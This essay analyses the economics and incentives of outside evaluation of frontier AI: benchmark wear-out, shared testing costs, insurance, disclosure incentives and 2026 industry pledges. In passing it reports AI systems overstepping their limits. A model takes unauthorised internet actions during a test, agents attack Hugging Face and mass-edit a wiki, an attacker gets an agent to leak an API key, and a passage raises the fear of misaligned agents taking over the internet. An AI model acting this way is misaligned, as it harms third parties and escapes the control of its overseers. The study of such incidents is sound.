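Unlike a lighthouse, which doesn't get dimmer as ships use it, many AI tests lose value over time, for two reasons that Esposito and Zhang combine in a formula. They measure how well a test question distinguishes between leading models as *φ(θ − c)(1 − z)*, where *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. *φ* is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model can answer, or that none can, doesn't separate them. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much models or their developers know about the question in advance, so a question with a *z* of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its power to distinguish between models.

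Models outgrow tests whether or not the tests are published. Models passed human-level performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its introduction. METR's original measure of how long a task AI agents can complete relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, and within weeks its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the new version as "nearly saturated". METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Developers have the same problem. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring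 Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes.

Experiments with people can also become less useful over time. METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the speedup. METR now considers this method unreliable.

Publishing a test can also wear it out. Test questions on the web can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Developers can also tune a model to a test's format or scoring. A published question set is therefore closer to a common-pool resource, such as a shared fishing ground, than to a pure public good, because anyone can use it but each developer that trains on it makes it less useful to the others.

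Keeping the questions secret slows this down. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of questions alongside open procedures, so that outsiders can see how the test works without seeing the questions. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose randomising private tests, because developers optimise for public leaderboards and evaluators can test only some of the abilities that matter to society.

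Keeping benchmark questions private doesn't always help, at least in simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. Switching to private questions brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results partly reflect their choices about what customers want.

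Test questions are also hard to keep secret when the developer controls the model. A tester who sends them to a model on a company's computers may be showing them to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators' private information.

Wear-out strengthens the case for outside funding. In the worked example, suppose models outgrew the suite so quickly that everyone got only a third of the expected benefit. The total value would be about 11.7, still more than the cost of 10, but the developers' share would be only 6.7, so they would no longer build it even if all five split the cost. Replacements may also become more expensive, because harder questions need rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang support this with data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a platform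 for expert data work, showing that work requiring more judgement pays more. Because test suites wear out, a one-time donation provides only a temporary benefit.

### Findings and tests that can do harm

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack, for example, could help a real attacker. Thurnherr and colleagues add that developing some tests requires classified data, and that private organisations can't work with the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating the problem, since much biological testing can use safer substitutes, such as measuring how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems.

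When an evaluator has to keep a finding secret, the public can still benefit if the developer fixes the problem. The public good in that case is the lower risk, which protects people who know nothing about the test. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety itself as the public good. But the public can't check whether anyone acted on a secret finding.

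Tests can cause a different problem by helping developers build more capable models. Dave and colleagues write that the longest-lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and give researchers a roadmap. A test of whether AI can carry out long research projects may warn the public, but it also gives developers a target. In the worked example, if faster development harmed everyone else by more than 25, building the suite would do more harm than good. The developers might well build it anyway, because they would still gain 10 by splitting the cost.

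The forum post *What’s the deal with evals* makes a related objection to charitable funding, advising readers to "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". If developers would have built a test anyway, a donor who funds it is paying for work they would have paid for themselves. This is a good objection to funding another coding benchmark, but a weaker one to funding independent checks of developers' results or tests whose results a company would rather not see, since developers have little reason to pay for either.

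### The 2023 consortium proposal

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a shared institution for this work. In September 2023 they listed six outside organisations evaluating the largest risks from frontier AI, though they did not claim the list was complete. They thought only one, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective and robust research, and that most of the others had close ties to the developers.

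They also worried that evaluators would duplicate one another's work and leave some risks untested. Half of them might study deception, for instance, while nobody studied whether AI was concentrating power in a few hands. Evaluators had no forum for sharing results and no agreed definitions or reporting standards. The proposed consortium would have brought developers and outside evaluators together to set priorities, assign evaluations and accredit the organisations that carried them out. The plan was to consult the people involved, do more research and hold workshops before writing a final proposal and raising money for it.

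The consortium doesn't seem to have come about in this form. Three years later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still described frontier companies as controlling the terms of evaluation. Other groups have taken up parts of the idea. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. They also contributed to STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose about their evaluations and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. The EU AI Office has its own consortium, but it covers only manipulation.

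Common standards make evaluations easier to compare, but they don't lead anyone to evaluate neglected risks. Assigning that work was the more ambitious part of the 2023 proposal, but who evaluates which risks still depends largely on which projects donors support and which companies grant access.

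## Can outside evaluation lower the industry's safety costs?

If outside evaluation saved developers money, they would have a reason to support it that didn't depend on donors or goodwill. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case that it would save money. They expect audits to reduce the cost of customers' checks, incidents, insurance, capital and legal uncertainty. It might also save money because one evaluator can build tests for several developers, so that each doesn't have to build its own.

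| Cost that might fall | Who would save | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Developers, or whoever funds the tests | Measured savings in set-up time, but no total for the industry |
| Customers' own checks | Businesses and government agencies | Argued, with poor cost data from the closest precedent |
| Incidents | Developers, their customers and the public | Faults fixed before release, but no estimate of the money saved |
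| Insurance and capital | Mainly developers with good safety practices | Argued |
| Legal uncertainty | Developers and customers who face claims | Argued |

### Building a test suite once

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose five developers need similar test suites. A suite costs $4 million to build and $0.5 million to run on one developer's models. If each developer builds and runs its own, the industry spends $22.5 million.

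Now suppose one evaluator builds a single suite and runs it for all five developers. Working with an outsider adds $1 million per developer for secure access, contracts and staff time. The total is $11.5 million, with $4 million for building the suite, $2.5 million for running it and $5 million for these added costs.

In general, let *N* be the number of developers, *F* the cost of building the suite and *c* the extra cost per developer of using an outsider. Building separately costs *NF*, while sharing costs *F + Nc*. Running costs are the same either way, so they drop out. Sharing is cheaper when

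*c < F(N − 1)/N*.

In the example, sharing saves money if the extra cost is below $3.2 million per developer. The limit would be $2 million with two developers and would approach the full $4 million with very many.

This saving disappears if the developers keep running their own tests. The industry would then pay the original $22.5 million plus the evaluator's $11.5 million, or $34 million. With these figures, developers would have to cut their own testing budgets by just over half before the industry saved anything.

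Developers could also share the suite and still test in-house. The table compares the options in millions of dollars. It assumes developers can share a suite among themselves at no coordination cost, which is generous.

| Arrangement | Building | Running | Access and coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer builds and runs its own suite | 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| One evaluator builds a suite and runs it for all | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.5 |
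| Developers keep their own suites and the evaluator adds another | 24 | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| Developers share one suite and run it themselves | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Developers and the evaluator all run one shared suite | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

In the cheapest arrangement, no outside evaluator tests the models. The fixed-cost argument therefore supports sharing tests, which developers could do through an industry body or free software, rather than outside evaluation. Adding an outside check costs another $7.5 million in the example, and the reason to pay for it is that outsiders have more cause to believe the result.

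Sharing saves more when tests wear out as quickly as METR's have, because new ones must then be built. If the suite in the example had to be replaced once, five developers working separately would pay another $20 million in total, while a shared evaluator would pay another $4 million. If the access arrangements could be reused, sharing would save $27 million instead of $11 million.

The best-measured saving in AI is in setting up existing tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes shared software for testing AI agents on nine benchmarks. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week without the software, but took hours with it. Running many tests in parallel also cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. These figures come from the software's builders and don't cover the harder work of inventing a good test.

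Shared software can also spread mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found a major bug in one of their scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps) after spending a significant amount on evaluations that used it. If a whole industry used one suite, a bug like that could affect everyone's results, but someone would only have to find and fix it once.

### The extra cost of using an outsider

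Whether outside evaluation saves money depends on *c*, which varies with what the evaluator needs to see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internal workings it could see.

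When auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, seeing one layer of the model's internal activity helped a lot, but seeing further layers added little.

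A developer worried about its secrets could therefore offer an evaluator more queries instead of deeper access, but only for some tests. The experiments used thousands of small classifiers and four language models, none of them frontier models. They show that *c* is partly negotiable, but not how large it is, because they did not estimate the cost of access.

More thorough audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which the lowest grade of audit typically takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The second takes months and adds interviews across the company, internal records and some continuous monitoring. The third takes several years. They expect automation to reduce some of these costs but say some will always remain.

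### What evaluations cost to run

Running a public benchmark is cheap by the standards of a large developer. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a later, slightly larger set of the same project's results, which cost about $46,000 in total. The median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks was roughly $800.

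Newer reported costs are higher per model but still modest. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on Earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, $2,502 on GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than $45 on each of the two cheapest models. *Video2World* (2026) tested nine coding agents on 222 tasks for about $9,700 in model fees, plus 286 hours on a graphics processor to score the results.

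A single test run can mislead because an agent may succeed once and fail on the next attempt, but repeating the tests multiplies their cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. It puts the cost of one PaperBench evaluation, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, at about $9,500.

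Tests that resemble real work are also harder to shorten. Researchers could cut the computing needed for older question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction so far for tests of agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Staff time probably costs more than computing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation of about 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated.

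The budget of AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, gives a rough idea of what such staff cost. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI sought $13 million to cover 14 people and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on runs would pay for one person for about a month. AVERI doesn't conduct audits itself, so the comparison is loose.

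A large developer would therefore save little if someone else paid for its benchmark runs. The cost matters much more to academics. According to the article on the compute bottleneck, one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829, which is more than some graduate students' annual travel budget.

The same article argues that the field pays repeatedly for the same evaluations, because an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each rerun a test that the developer has already run. It proposes that they all publish full records in a common format so that others can reuse them. That sounds sensible, but nobody seems to have counted the duplicate runs. Reuel and colleagues found that published repeats are rare, so if duplication is common, most of it must be unpublished. Some duplication is also useful, because a second run can show that the first was wrong.

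### Why developers would keep their own tests

Developers need test results throughout their work, while an outside evaluator usually sees only a few versions of a model. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes how agent developers retest after each change to the instructions, scaffold or model. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, costs several hundred dollars, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

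Pythia, a family of research models, is an extreme case. Its makers released 2,464 intermediate versions so that others could study how training works. Evaluating all of them could cost more than training the models did. No developer would wait for an outsider to approve each step of training like this.

Someone inside the company also has to understand and fix what an outsider finds. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson from penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their computer systems. The outside testers sometimes find weaknesses that a well-qualified internal team missed, but their work builds on the internal team's and doesn't replace it.

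Paying for two separate sets of tests can also improve safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's tests and an evaluator's tests each miss 20% of serious faults. Only 4% of faults escape both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure could stay close to 20% if both use the same suite, because they may miss the same faults. The $34 million arrangement in the earlier example might then be worth the extra money, although it's the most expensive in the table.

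Developers can still reasonably replace some of their own tests with outside evaluations. A developer might stop maintaining a test that it uses only before a major release and that needs scarce experts, such as a study of whether a model helps people with laboratory work. An evaluator that serves several developers can keep those experts busy all year. Cheap tests that engineers run every day are poor candidates for outsourcing.

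### Savings from shared testing in other industries

The best figures on savings come from the chemicals industry. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept safety tests that companies ran in other member countries, provided the tests follow common methods. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that this and related cooperation saved governments and industry about €309.5 million a year, after subtracting about €8.4 million in costs. The OECD still uses that estimate for the system, which now covers its 38 members and seven other countries.

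Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the saving. The safety tests for a new pesticide cost around €21.5 million, and companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year and sold each in 3.5 regions on average. The OECD assumed that without common rules, companies would have to repeat 35% of the testing in each additional region. Repeating that share of the tests for 11 pesticides, in 2.5 additional regions each, would cost about €207 million a year.

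Companies supplied the figures for testing costs, but the 35% is an estimate, based on industry surveys, of what would happen without the agreement. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million, still far more than the programme costs.

This saving comes from governments accepting the same evidence, whoever ran the tests. For AI, a developer would test a model once and send the results to several governments. Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and testing, offered something similar when it announced a partnership with the American institute. Developers could test once with Scale and share the results with a network of government institutes, which would spare governments the cost of building their own facilities. Scale gave no figures and had a commercial interest in promoting the service. The saving would also be small unless several governments would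 otherwise demand separate tests, and so far most government testing of frontier models has been voluntary.

Product-testing laboratories are closer to outside evaluators. Underwriters Laboratories certifies products from toys to electronics, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. According to Brundage and colleagues, large laboratories save money by using the same equipment, engineers and accreditation procedures for many kinds of product. Building equivalent expertise would be expensive for a manufacturer.

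They don't put a figure on the saving. Manufacturers pay laboratories instead of building their own, which suggests that the saving is real, but some pay because a regulator or retailer requires an outside certificate. AI evaluators also have fewer customers to spread their costs across. A laboratory can use one piece of equipment on thousands of products, whereas a frontier evaluator may have five or six developers to work with, each with its own internal systems.

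Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, is a good precedent for making safety visible to buyers, but it doesn't show that outside testing makes safety cheaper. It has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers initially complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo did so five months later. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings help to sell cars. They still have to meet the legal requirements for selling a car, so Euro NCAP's tests are an addition to the required ones.

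### Customers' own checks

A bank or hospital that wants to use an AI model has to decide whether the model is safe enough, and thousands of other organisations may ask the same questions about it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared audit would reduce this work, especially for customers without their own AI safety experts. The formula for sharing a test suite applies here too, with *N* as the number of customers instead of developers. Because *N* is so large, sharing saves money unless using the audit costs each customer almost as much as doing its own checks.

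Most of the direct saving would go to customers. A developer would gain if it spent less time answering customers' questions, or if customers bought sooner or paid more.

The US government has tried this with cloud computing. Under its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), independent assessors examine a cloud service's security, and agencies can then reuse the assessment. *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that reuse saves money for agencies and cloud providers and speeds up adoption. But each agency still has to review the documents and issue its own authorisation.

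For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what it cost to obtain an authorisation under the programme. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted costs in different ways, and few had data on actual spending. GAO concluded that the lack of consistent data would make it hard to tell whether the programme was meeting its goal of reducing costs.

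FedRAMP authorisations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. But the government requires agencies to use the programme, so the increase doesn't show that they found it cheaper. Nine agencies said they also used cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation. Some providers complained that the outside assessors were inconsistent, which weakens the case for relying on one assessment everywhere.

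An AI audit would leave customers with more to check than a cloud security assessment does. A hospital needs to know how a model behaves with its own records and staff, and an audit of the developer can't show that. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect users in high-risk settings to need separate assessments.

### Preventing incidents

An evaluator can save a developer money by finding a fault before it causes an incident. The developer avoids emergency repairs, lost customers and lawsuits, while its customers and the public avoid the harm. Competitors who didn't pay for the audit may also benefit, because one company's failure can make customers distrust the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, in which one producer sold contaminated baby formula and consumers distrusted Chinese milk products for at least a decade.

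Evaluators have found faults that developers then fixed, but it's hard to say what those faults would have cost. Some would never have led to an incident, and developers might have found others themselves.

Whether outside evaluation saves a developer money depends heavily on guesses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $500 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If outside evaluation reduced that chance by a quarter, it would save an average of $2.5 million a year, barely more than each developer's $2.3 million share of the evaluator's bill in the earlier example. If it reduced the chance by a tenth, it would save only $1 million, and the developer would lose money. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers for frontier AI.

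The calculation also counts only the developer's own losses. If the same incident cost other people $5 billion, reducing its chance by a tenth would be worth another $10 million a year to them. Outside evaluation could therefore be well worth its cost to society even if it raises the developer's expenses. It may also find faults that are expensive to repair or that delay a launch, and the developer will notice those costs more readily than the savings from an avoided incident.

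### Insurance and the cost of capital

Insurers have little experience of frontier AI, and some have moved to exclude AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give insurers reliable information about each developer's risks. Insurers could then offer cover where they now refuse it, and charge less to developers with good safety practices. A business that used an audited model might also get better terms.

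Audits can make insurance cheaper for one developer without lowering the industry's total costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer's insured losses average $2 million a year and another's average $6 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each the $4 million average plus $1 million for uncertainty, collecting $10 million in total. If audits reveal the difference and cut the uncertainty charge to $0.25 million, the safer developer pays $2.25 million and the riskier one pays $6.25 million. Total premiums fall by only $1.5 million, which wouldn't cover two audits at $2.3 million each.

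The savings would be larger if the second developer made its models safer to lower its premium. Audits could also keep the safer developer buying insurance, since it otherwise has little reason to pay $5 million to cover average losses of $2 million. Economists call this adverse selection, where low-risk customers drop out and leave the insurer with high-risk ones.

No published figures show that an audit has lowered an AI developer's premium. Brundage and colleagues point to cyber insurance, which they say struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data, but they don't report how much prices changed. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has proposed a standard that would take audits into account, but it has a commercial interest in the idea. Two of its staff co-wrote the Brundage paper, and Kahn lists the company among AVERI's funders.

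Brundage and colleagues also think insurance can help most with ordinary failures when businesses use AI. They are less hopeful about the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which are the risks many evaluators study.

Investors might also accept a lower return from a company whose risks they understood better. For a company raising $10 billion, lowering the return investors demand by even a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million a year. An effect that small would be very hard to separate from the other things that affect the price of an AI company's shares or debt. Kahn reported in January 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing that November, that investors might demand audits. This was a prediction, and it did not measure any effect on the cost of capital.

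### Legal uncertainty

Courts and regulators haven't settled how careful a company must be when it releases or uses a frontier model, so a company that seems careful today may later look negligent. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit would help by recording, before anything went wrong, that the company had followed recognised practices. The record could shorten a legal dispute or help the company defend itself. A clearer idea of what the law expects could also reduce the money the company sets aside for claims.

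Some of this would save everyone money, since fewer disputes mean lower legal fees. But if an audit helps a developer avoid paying compensation, the person who was harmed may bear the cost instead. That lowers the developer's costs without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits.

An audit can also weaken a company's legal position. If an evaluator reports a serious weakness and the company releases the model anyway, the report may help prove that the company knew about the danger. Its lawyers might therefore prefer a narrow audit or no audit at all.

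Evaluators also face legal risks. A developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, and an evaluator is usually much smaller than the companies it examines. In response, evaluators may charge more or refuse to assess the riskiest systems, where an independent assessment would be most useful.

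## Why would a company let evaluators in?

Letting evaluators in burdens a developer immediately, while the benefits come later and go partly to others. Developers have still become more open to outside evaluation. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies promised outside audits, and two of those companies also promised much closer access.

### What the company pays

The evaluator's fee may be a developer's smallest expense in an evaluation. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but the developer's staff still have to set up access, find documents, answer questions and check the draft. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for putting substantial effort into a process that had no template.

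The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on its member companies' practices, describes other drawbacks for developers. Repeating a developer's tests thoroughly takes a lot of time and computing power. An exact repeat may be impossible if the tests rely on trade secrets or on computer systems that the developer can't safely share. An outsider can also review the developer's whole argument for releasing a model, from the test results to the decision, but this works best when there is time for several rounds of questions. Developers have little time just before a launch, and a delay hurts them more if a competitor is about to release its own model.

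Access also creates legal risks. A critical report could end up as evidence in a lawsuit. An evaluator who can read almost everything may also come across the company's legal advice, and in the United States, a company that shows such advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of court.

Letting evaluators in can also bring a company bad publicity. Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that METR's November assessment worried people in the field because it suggested that the top companies might be close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Some of these people called for new regulation.

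### Two security incidents at METR

Developers also worry that an evaluator will leak their secrets. In August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the application, and a flaw in it switched off the login check without warning, leaving the application open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, got one of the agents to reveal the key that METR used to run models, and used the key for three weeks. The key worked only for models that were already public, but the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

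METR was slow to notice the theft because its normal work uses so many tokens and produces so many error messages. The key also had no spending limit. The theft gives a rough idea of how much computing power developers donate, since an extra $200,000 a week didn't stand out.

In May, hackers began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing their login details. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any private data.

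The only known loss was therefore the free credits. METR believes nobody took its most sensitive information, such as details of model architectures, release dates and internal incidents, or any output from private models. This is METR's own account, though an outside security firm, Calif, confirmed its findings about the March theft. METR called both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts.

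A developer would probably worry more about the exposed database than about the stolen credits. An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets belonging to each, so one successful attack could expose them all. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, using its equipment, which is one reason a developer might prefer embedding. OpenAI has set up a secure on-site environment for its embedded assessors. But a company can more easily watch and restrict evaluators who use its equipment.

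### What the company gains

The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. An outsider who follows the written procedure may find a programming error or discover that slightly rewording a question changes the model's answer.

If several outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods and reach similar conclusions, the developer can be more confident in the claim. If they find a new danger, the developer can change its safety plans before the danger causes harm.

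Supplementation means bringing in skills or information that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist may recognise a risk that an AI researcher would miss, and some tests require classified information. With outside help, the developer doesn't need a large permanent team for every possible risk.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said government institutes and private evaluators had tested its o3 model "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks".

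A company could get most of these benefits from consultants who reported only to its managers. To gain credibility, it has to let the evaluator speak publicly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House in September about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies need credibility most after an incident, when few critics will accept the company's own account. After its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the British institute, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

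A good reputation for safety can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that many of its recruits had joined because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which "almost without fail" then become more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It's a plausible account of how outside evaluation could spread, but Amodei is describing the benefits of Anthropic's own strategy.

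Companies may hope that voluntary checks will spare them stricter rules. Six of them agreed to audits in September, and Duball then reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. This is weak evidence that the promise of audits made the difference, because the administration might have chosen self-regulation anyway. The reaction to METR's November report suggests that outside evaluation can also increase the pressure for regulation.

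Evaluators might also help competitors slow down together. A developer may be willing to spend longer on safety if its rivals do the same, but it has to know whether they are keeping their promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making such promises verifiable.

### Why careful developers may go unrewarded

Adverse selection, which can drive safer companies out of an insurance market, can also affect the market for AI models. The economist George Akerlof described it in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling them.

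Suppose, with invented figures, that customers would pay $10 extra for a model from a careful developer, and that being careful costs the developer $4 per customer. If customers can't tell which developers are careful but think half of them are, they'll pay $5 extra for any model. A careful developer keeps $1 after the cost of being careful, while a careless one keeps all $5.

Some careful developers will therefore stop being careful or leave the market. Once only a fifth are still careful, customers will pay just $2 extra, and a careful developer loses $2 per customer. Eventually nobody is careful, even though customers would have paid more than care costs.

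An outside evaluation that customers trust can prevent this. A developer that proves it is careful can charge the full $10 and keep $6, minus the cost of the evaluation. Being careful then pays as long as the evaluation costs less than $6 per customer.

This works only if customers care enough about safety. If most of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers, customers might pay only $3 extra for care that costs the developer $4. The developer would then lose money by being careful, even if everyone could see how careful it was.

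### When silence looks bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Others now call this argument unravelling.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, customers assume that each has the average score of 50. The developer with 90 does better by publishing. Customers then assume that the other four average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The developers with 50 and 30 follow for the same reason. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

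Fewer developers publish when proof is expensive. The table shows who does so at different costs, measured in the same units as the scores.

| Cost of proof | Scores that developers publish | What customers assume about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 10 |
| 15 | 90, 70, 50 | 20 |
| 25 | 90, 70 | 30 |
| 45 | None | 50 |

If publishing costs 15, for example, the developer with a score of 30 is left with 15 if it publishes, but customers treat it as a 20 if it stays silent. If publishing costs 45, even the best developer is better off saying nothing. The costs of staff time, leaks and lawsuits therefore affect how much the public can learn from a company's silence.

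Customers also have to know that a company that published no evaluation could have published one. They couldn't tell this from METR's pilot in early 2026, because companies could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR prepared a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn.

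Suppose METR had invited ten companies and only four appeared in the public report. Readers couldn't tell whether each of the other six had refused, been too busy or left after an unfavourable private report. If one had left because of bad findings, readers would have no more reason to suspect it than the other five. In the real pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether any other company started and withdrew.

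METR's other choices also made it hard for a careful company to stand out. It avoided comparing companies, let them anonymise or remove non-public information, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these decisions, and that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

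There was a reasonable case for the silent exit in a first attempt, because a company can't know in advance what an evaluator will find and might refuse to start if it couldn't leave quietly. In return, METR got unusually deep access. But as a permanent arrangement, the silent exit would protect the companies with the worst results. Announcing an evaluation at the start, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in autumn 2026, mostly solves this problem because people will notice if no report appears.

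Evaluators can test a company's public models without its involvement. METR did this in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen models, which were made by Chinese companies. But evaluators can't examine unreleased models or internal practices this way.

### How taking part can hurt a careful company

When only some companies let evaluators in, those companies can look worse than the ones that don't. Imagine two developers whose systems each have five serious faults. One invites an evaluator, who finds and publishes four of them, while the other invites nobody. Someone who counts published faults will think the first developer is more dangerous, although it can now fix four of its five faults and the other may not know about any of its own.

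The unravelling argument depends on people treating silence as bad news, but journalists and legislators often react to published reports instead. METR's November assessment drew attention to how fast AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, although Amodei had written in September that AI across the industry was starting to build its successors. Companies that had not let anyone measure their progress avoided that attention.

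A company that takes part also takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. Its rivals may also learn from what the evaluator publishes, which is why Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment. The removal protected Anthropic's position and may have slowed the race a little, but it left the public with weaker evidence, and providing that evidence was why Anthropic had accepted scrutiny.

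Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, which would remove the disadvantage of going first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is wary of letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that slow everyone down. That is a reason to examine such rules closely, but a company that opens up alone is still at a disadvantage.

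### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei made the commitment on 12 September, after several embarrassing months for the industry. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the public had since learned that other agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki. That week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

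In the essay, Amodei argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to control it. Amodei also worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

The essay proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. According to Nolan, Amodei said the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

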